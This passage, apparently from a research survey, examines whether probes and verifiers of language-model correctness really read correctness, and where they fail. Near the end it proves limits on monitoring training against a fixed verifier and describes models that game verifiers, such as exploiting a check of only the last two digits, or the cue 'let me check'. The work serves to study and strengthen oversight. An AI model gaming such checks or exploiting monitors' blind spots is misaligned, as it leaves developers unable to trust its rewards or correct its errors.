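The medical study's paired design is stronger evidence than its test with shuffled labels. Mishra and colleagues took 500 exam questions from the MedQA dataset and paired each with its right answer and one wrong answer. Every question therefore appears once with each label, so a probe that read only the question would score at chance. This rules out question difficulty, the correlate behind many other results, but not differences between right and wrong answers, such as how specific they are. A classifier given only the answers would test for those differences.

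They also had a language model rewrite every question and answer in four styles, keeping correctness fixed: textbook prose, a patient's own words, a clinical note and casual internet language. They trained linear probes on the textbook versions for four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then changed one thing at a time. The probes' average AUROC on new textbook questions was 0.775.

| Change from the training data | Average change in AUROC |
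|---|---|
| Different medical specialties | −0.03 |
| Different writing style | −0.10 |
| MMLU-medical, another exam set | −0.12 |
| MedMCQA, another exam set | −0.21 |

The probes don't simply recognise textbook prose. Specialty hardly mattered, and changing the style caused only a modest loss, considering how unusual some of the rewritten text was. Rewrites by a second language model caused a similar loss, 0.08. On 84 questions written by members of the public, the probes for the two larger models still reached 0.70 and 0.68, although those for the smaller models reached only 0.61 and 0.54.

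The probes' low AUROCs on MedMCQA, between 0.52 and 0.60, are the main reason to doubt that they read correctness itself. To test whether the question format caused the low scores, the researchers rewrote 100 of these questions in MedQA's format without changing the answers. The AUROC was 0.561 before the change and 0.559 after. By elimination, they suspect that the cause is how MedMCQA's wrong answers were written. This would fit a probe that partly reads how plausible an answer looks, but the models may also know less about the topics in MedMCQA.

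A verifier's results on new data can mislead. It may fail only because a threshold no longer fits, or succeed because the correlate works there too. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* tested predictors of whether a program would pass its tests, using one set of algorithmic puzzles and one of practical tasks that involve software libraries. Predictors trained on one set did almost as well on the other as predictors trained there. For Qwen3-Coder, predictors trained on the puzzles scored 0.58 to 0.66 on the practical tasks, compared with 0.59 to 0.69 for those trained on the practical tasks.

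According to the paper, the predictors transferred largely because they detected problems on which the model tends to fail. When the programming language changed instead, pooled AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.81, but AUROCs within problems were only 0.58 to 0.64. Transfer tests therefore need a within-problem figure as well. The paper computes its confidence intervals by resampling whole problems, because ten attempts at one problem are not independent.

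The same study trained predictors of whether the model's own yes-or-no verdict on a program was right. For verdicts, no such shortcut carries over between the two sets. Every trained predictor for Qwen3-Coder fell to between 0.45 and 0.49 when it moved from the puzzles to the practical tasks.

A narrower version of the transfer test leaves some kinds of error out of training and checks whether the verifier still detects them. Goel and colleagues did this with arithmetic mistakes and Kim and colleagues with mistakes by agents, and both found that detection held up. This result rules out a verifier that memorised the marks of particular errors, but not one that reacts to anything a researcher has edited. Counterfactual pairs have the same weakness. The best protection is the design in which the valid and invalid steps have exactly the same text.

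### Regressing out known correlates

A researcher who can't collect new data can try to remove the correlates from the existing data by fitting a regression that predicts each hidden state from them and subtracting the prediction. The researcher then trains a new probe on what remains.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim that language models represent different types of reasoning differently. The researchers took 250 problems from each of three test sets, labelled deductive, inductive and abductive (finding the best explanation for some observations), and gave them to Qwen3-14B. A linear probe on layer 32 identified the type with 100% accuracy. When the researchers regressed out the source of each problem, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from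 guessing.

They conclude that the separation came entirely from format. But all the deductive problems came from one test set, all the inductive ones from another and all the abductive ones from the third, so grouping the problems by source is the same as grouping them by reasoning type. Regressing out the source subtracts each test set's average hidden state, which is also the average for its reasoning type, and leaves all three averages close to zero. With weights of zero, the slope of the logistic-regression loss depends only on the differences between these averages, so a linear probe has nothing to learn.

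Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented reasoning types perfectly, so the fall doesn't show that the model lacks distinct representations of them. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have removed real signal and suggest regressing out only the number of options and the length. Their result does show that the original 100% accuracy was no evidence that the model distinguishes reasoning types, because a probe for the source also scored 100% and these data can't separate source from reasoning type.

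Partial overlap causes a milder form of the same problem. Let $t$ be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let a correlate $c$, also +1 or −1, agree with $t$ in 95% of cases. With both values equally common, their correlation is 0.9. If one number in the hidden state equals $t$ exactly, regressing out $c$ leaves

$$t - 0.9\,c = \begin{cases} \pm 0.1 & \text{where } t \text{ and } c \text{ agree} \\ \pm 1.9 & \text{where they differ} \end{cases}$$

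In 95% of cases the signal shrinks to a tenth of its size, and ordinary variation in the hidden state could easily hide it. A fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence against a probe when the correlate and the property overlap heavily. The method can also remove too little, because linear regression leaves any non-linear trace of the correlate in place. Collecting more cases where $t$ and $c$ differ avoids both problems.

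### What failed steering shows

Causal tests change the model's hidden state and measure how its behavior changes. Steering adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden state, and ablation removes the component along that direction. If the probe has found the model's internal signal that its answer is wrong, we might expect steering away from "wrong" to improve its answers.

Roy and colleagues added the direction that separated right from wrong trivia answers to their seven models at six strengths, at one layer and one token position. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers.

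Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their probe to improve reasoning. Subtracting the error direction raised accuracy by at most four points, and at the highest strength it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by six. In a patching experiment, they mixed hidden states from a correct attempt into a new one. With an equal mixture, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero, presumably because the mixed states didn't fit the surrounding text. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can help detect errors but not correct them.

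The other two attempts, choosing among sampled solutions and asking the model to try again, don't test causation because neither changes the hidden state. Asking for a retry only on wrong solutions, as a perfect detector would, raised accuracy by just one point. Even a perfect probe would therefore have failed, because the limit was the model's ability to correct its answers.

A probe can read correctness perfectly and still be useless for steering. Let the hidden state be $h = (u, k)$, where $k$ is 1 when the attempt is right and 0 when it is wrong, and suppose that the later layers use only $u$. A probe on $k$ has an AUROC of 1, but adding any amount to $k$ doesn't change the output. The failed steering shows that the model doesn't use this direction, but it isn't evidence that the probe misreads correctness. Steering can also fail on trivia questions because no shift along a "true" direction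 can supply a fact the model never learned, such as the name of a river.

A finding about whether a model uses a direction holds only for the layer, position and strength of the intervention. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell an unused direction from a badly calibrated intervention. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that ablation has a related problem. If the hidden state stores a property twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy, removing that copy leaves the second intact. A model that depends on the property may then behave as before by using the second copy.

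Jiang found this in small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After the probe's direction was ablated, a newly trained probe was typically as accurate as before. A stronger method removes one direction after another until no linear probe beats chance. Ablating only the probe's direction had made the representations in two pretrained models look unimportant, but removing all of these directions reduced the models' accuracy relative to chance by 71% and 89%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

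Being able to steer a model's verdict along a direction doesn't prove that the direction tracks correctness. Marks and Tegmark found that a direction for probable text changed a model's verdicts on truth even though it classified truth poorly. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* learned six directions in each of several layers that control whether a model judges a program correct. In some layers of gpt-oss-20b, copying the values along these directions from one input to another transferred the verdict more than 90% of the time. Yet in a new programming language, a probe on those directions predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than a probe on random directions. For Qwen3-Coder, the learned directions did help, beating the best non-causal method by 0.04 AUROC.

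Comparison with random directions matters in steering experiments too. Sahoo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B towards a different reasoning type on up to 15 problems it had got wrong, and it then solved 40% of them. With random steering of the same size, it solved 32% on average, and five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one.

### What the verifier's own scores cannot reveal

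Every useful test above needs some information about correctness that the verifier didn't supply. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) that anyone monitoring a model trained against a fixed verifier needs such information.

In their setting, the verifier accepts or rejects each response and never rejects a correct one. The monitor sees everything the training run produces: prompts, responses, verdicts, the model's weights and the gradients. It has no other information about which responses are correct. Two possible worlds have the same prompts, verifier, starting model and training procedure, but in one, every response the verifier accepts is correct, while in the other, some accepted responses are wrong.

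The proof goes through training one step at a time:

1. Both runs start from the same weights, so their records are identical at the outset.
2. Suppose the records are identical up to some step. With the same random choices, both runs draw the same prompt and sample the same response.
3. The verifier is the same, so it returns the same verdict. Both runs then make the same update and add the same entry to the record.
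4. The records are therefore identical at every later step.

A monitor that uses only the record must make the same decision in both worlds. An alarm would be false in the first world, and silence would miss the errors in the second. With randomness in training, the monitor's detection rate in the second world equals its false-alarm rate in the first. More logging can't help, and neither can the hidden states, because the monitor can compute them from weights and text that are the same in both worlds.

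Moya and colleagues prove two further limits in the same way. Even with the information that some accepted responses are wrong, a monitor can't be guaranteed to identify which ones. And any correction based on the record alone that is guaranteed to make errors rarer will also make correct responses rarer in some possible world.

The theorem excludes only guarantees that hold in every possible world, so a monitor can still work well in practice. A monitor that can do arithmetic has outside knowledge, since it can rule out any world in which 7 × 8 = 54 counts as correct. A probe trained on reliable correctness labels also has outside information. The most direct way to tell the possible worlds apart is to have someone check whether particular accepted responses are correct. If 5% of accepted responses are wrong, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong response,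 because $0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$.

Audits can also improve training. Moya and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits of each answer. Each prompt contained a hint in which only the last two digits were right. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the team audited a random quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to train the model away from the errors, 95.2% of the answers were correct.

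### A worked audit

Suppose a probe scores a model's attempts at a test set of 100 mathematics problems, with 20 attempts per problem. The model gets 16 of the 20 attempts right on each of the 50 easy problems and 4 right on each of the 50 hard ones. The probe's pooled AUROC is 0.88.

The developer doesn't know what the probe reads. It mainly reads whether the problem is easy, and it uses whether an attempt ends by checking its answer only to separate attempts at equally difficult problems. On every problem, three quarters of the right attempts and one quarter of the wrong ones end with a check. Small random variations break any ties.

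| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Shuffle all the labels and retrain | AUROC 0.50 |
| Predict from the question alone | AUROC 0.80 |
| Shuffle the labels within each problem and retrain | AUROC 0.80 |
| Compare attempts at the same problem | AUROC 0.75 |
| Same comparison, using only the presence of a check | AUROC 0.75 |
| Same comparison, where both attempts have a check or neither does | AUROC 0.50 |
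| Put an error in a right attempt and keep the check | Original scores higher in 103 of 200 pairs |
| Delete the check from a right attempt | Score falls in 191 of 200 pairs |

The result of the full shuffle only makes a leak or a bug less likely. The question-only baseline shows that difficulty could account for 0.30 of the probe's 0.38 lead over chance, and shuffling within problems gives the same figure without having to specify what makes a problem hard.

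A classifier that looks only for a check does as well as the probe within problems, so the probe's within-problem score doesn't establish that it detects correctness. Each easy problem has 16 × 4 = 64 pairs of a right and a wrong attempt. Only the right attempt has a check in 36 of them, only the wrong one has a check in 4, and the two are alike in 24. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is (36 + 12)/64 = 0.75. The hard problems give the same numbers. When both attempts have a check or both lack one, the probe does no better than chance. The edited pairs confirm that it responds to the check and not to the error.

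A transfer test or a steering experiment could have misled the developer here. If a newer model with the same success rates ends every attempt with a check, the pooled AUROC is still 0.80, which looks like a modest loss, but the within-problem AUROC is 0.50. If adding the probe's direction raises the share of attempts with a check from 50% to 85% and leaves accuracy at 50%, the model clearly uses the direction, even though the direction doesn't represent correctness.

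The probe is still useful, even for choosing among the 20 attempts. The attempt it scores highest is right on 12/13 of the easy problems and 3/7 of the hard ones, or 68% overall, compared with 50% for a random choice. As a training reward, the probe would fail the same way as the verifier that passed any answer containing "let me check".

To test whether the hidden states hold a better signal of correctness, the developer trains a new probe on edited pairs that differ only in whether the working contains an error. On 200 pairs with a kind of error left out of training, the probe scores the correct version higher in 138. Random guessing would almost never do that well, and neither difficulty nor the presence of a check can explain the result.
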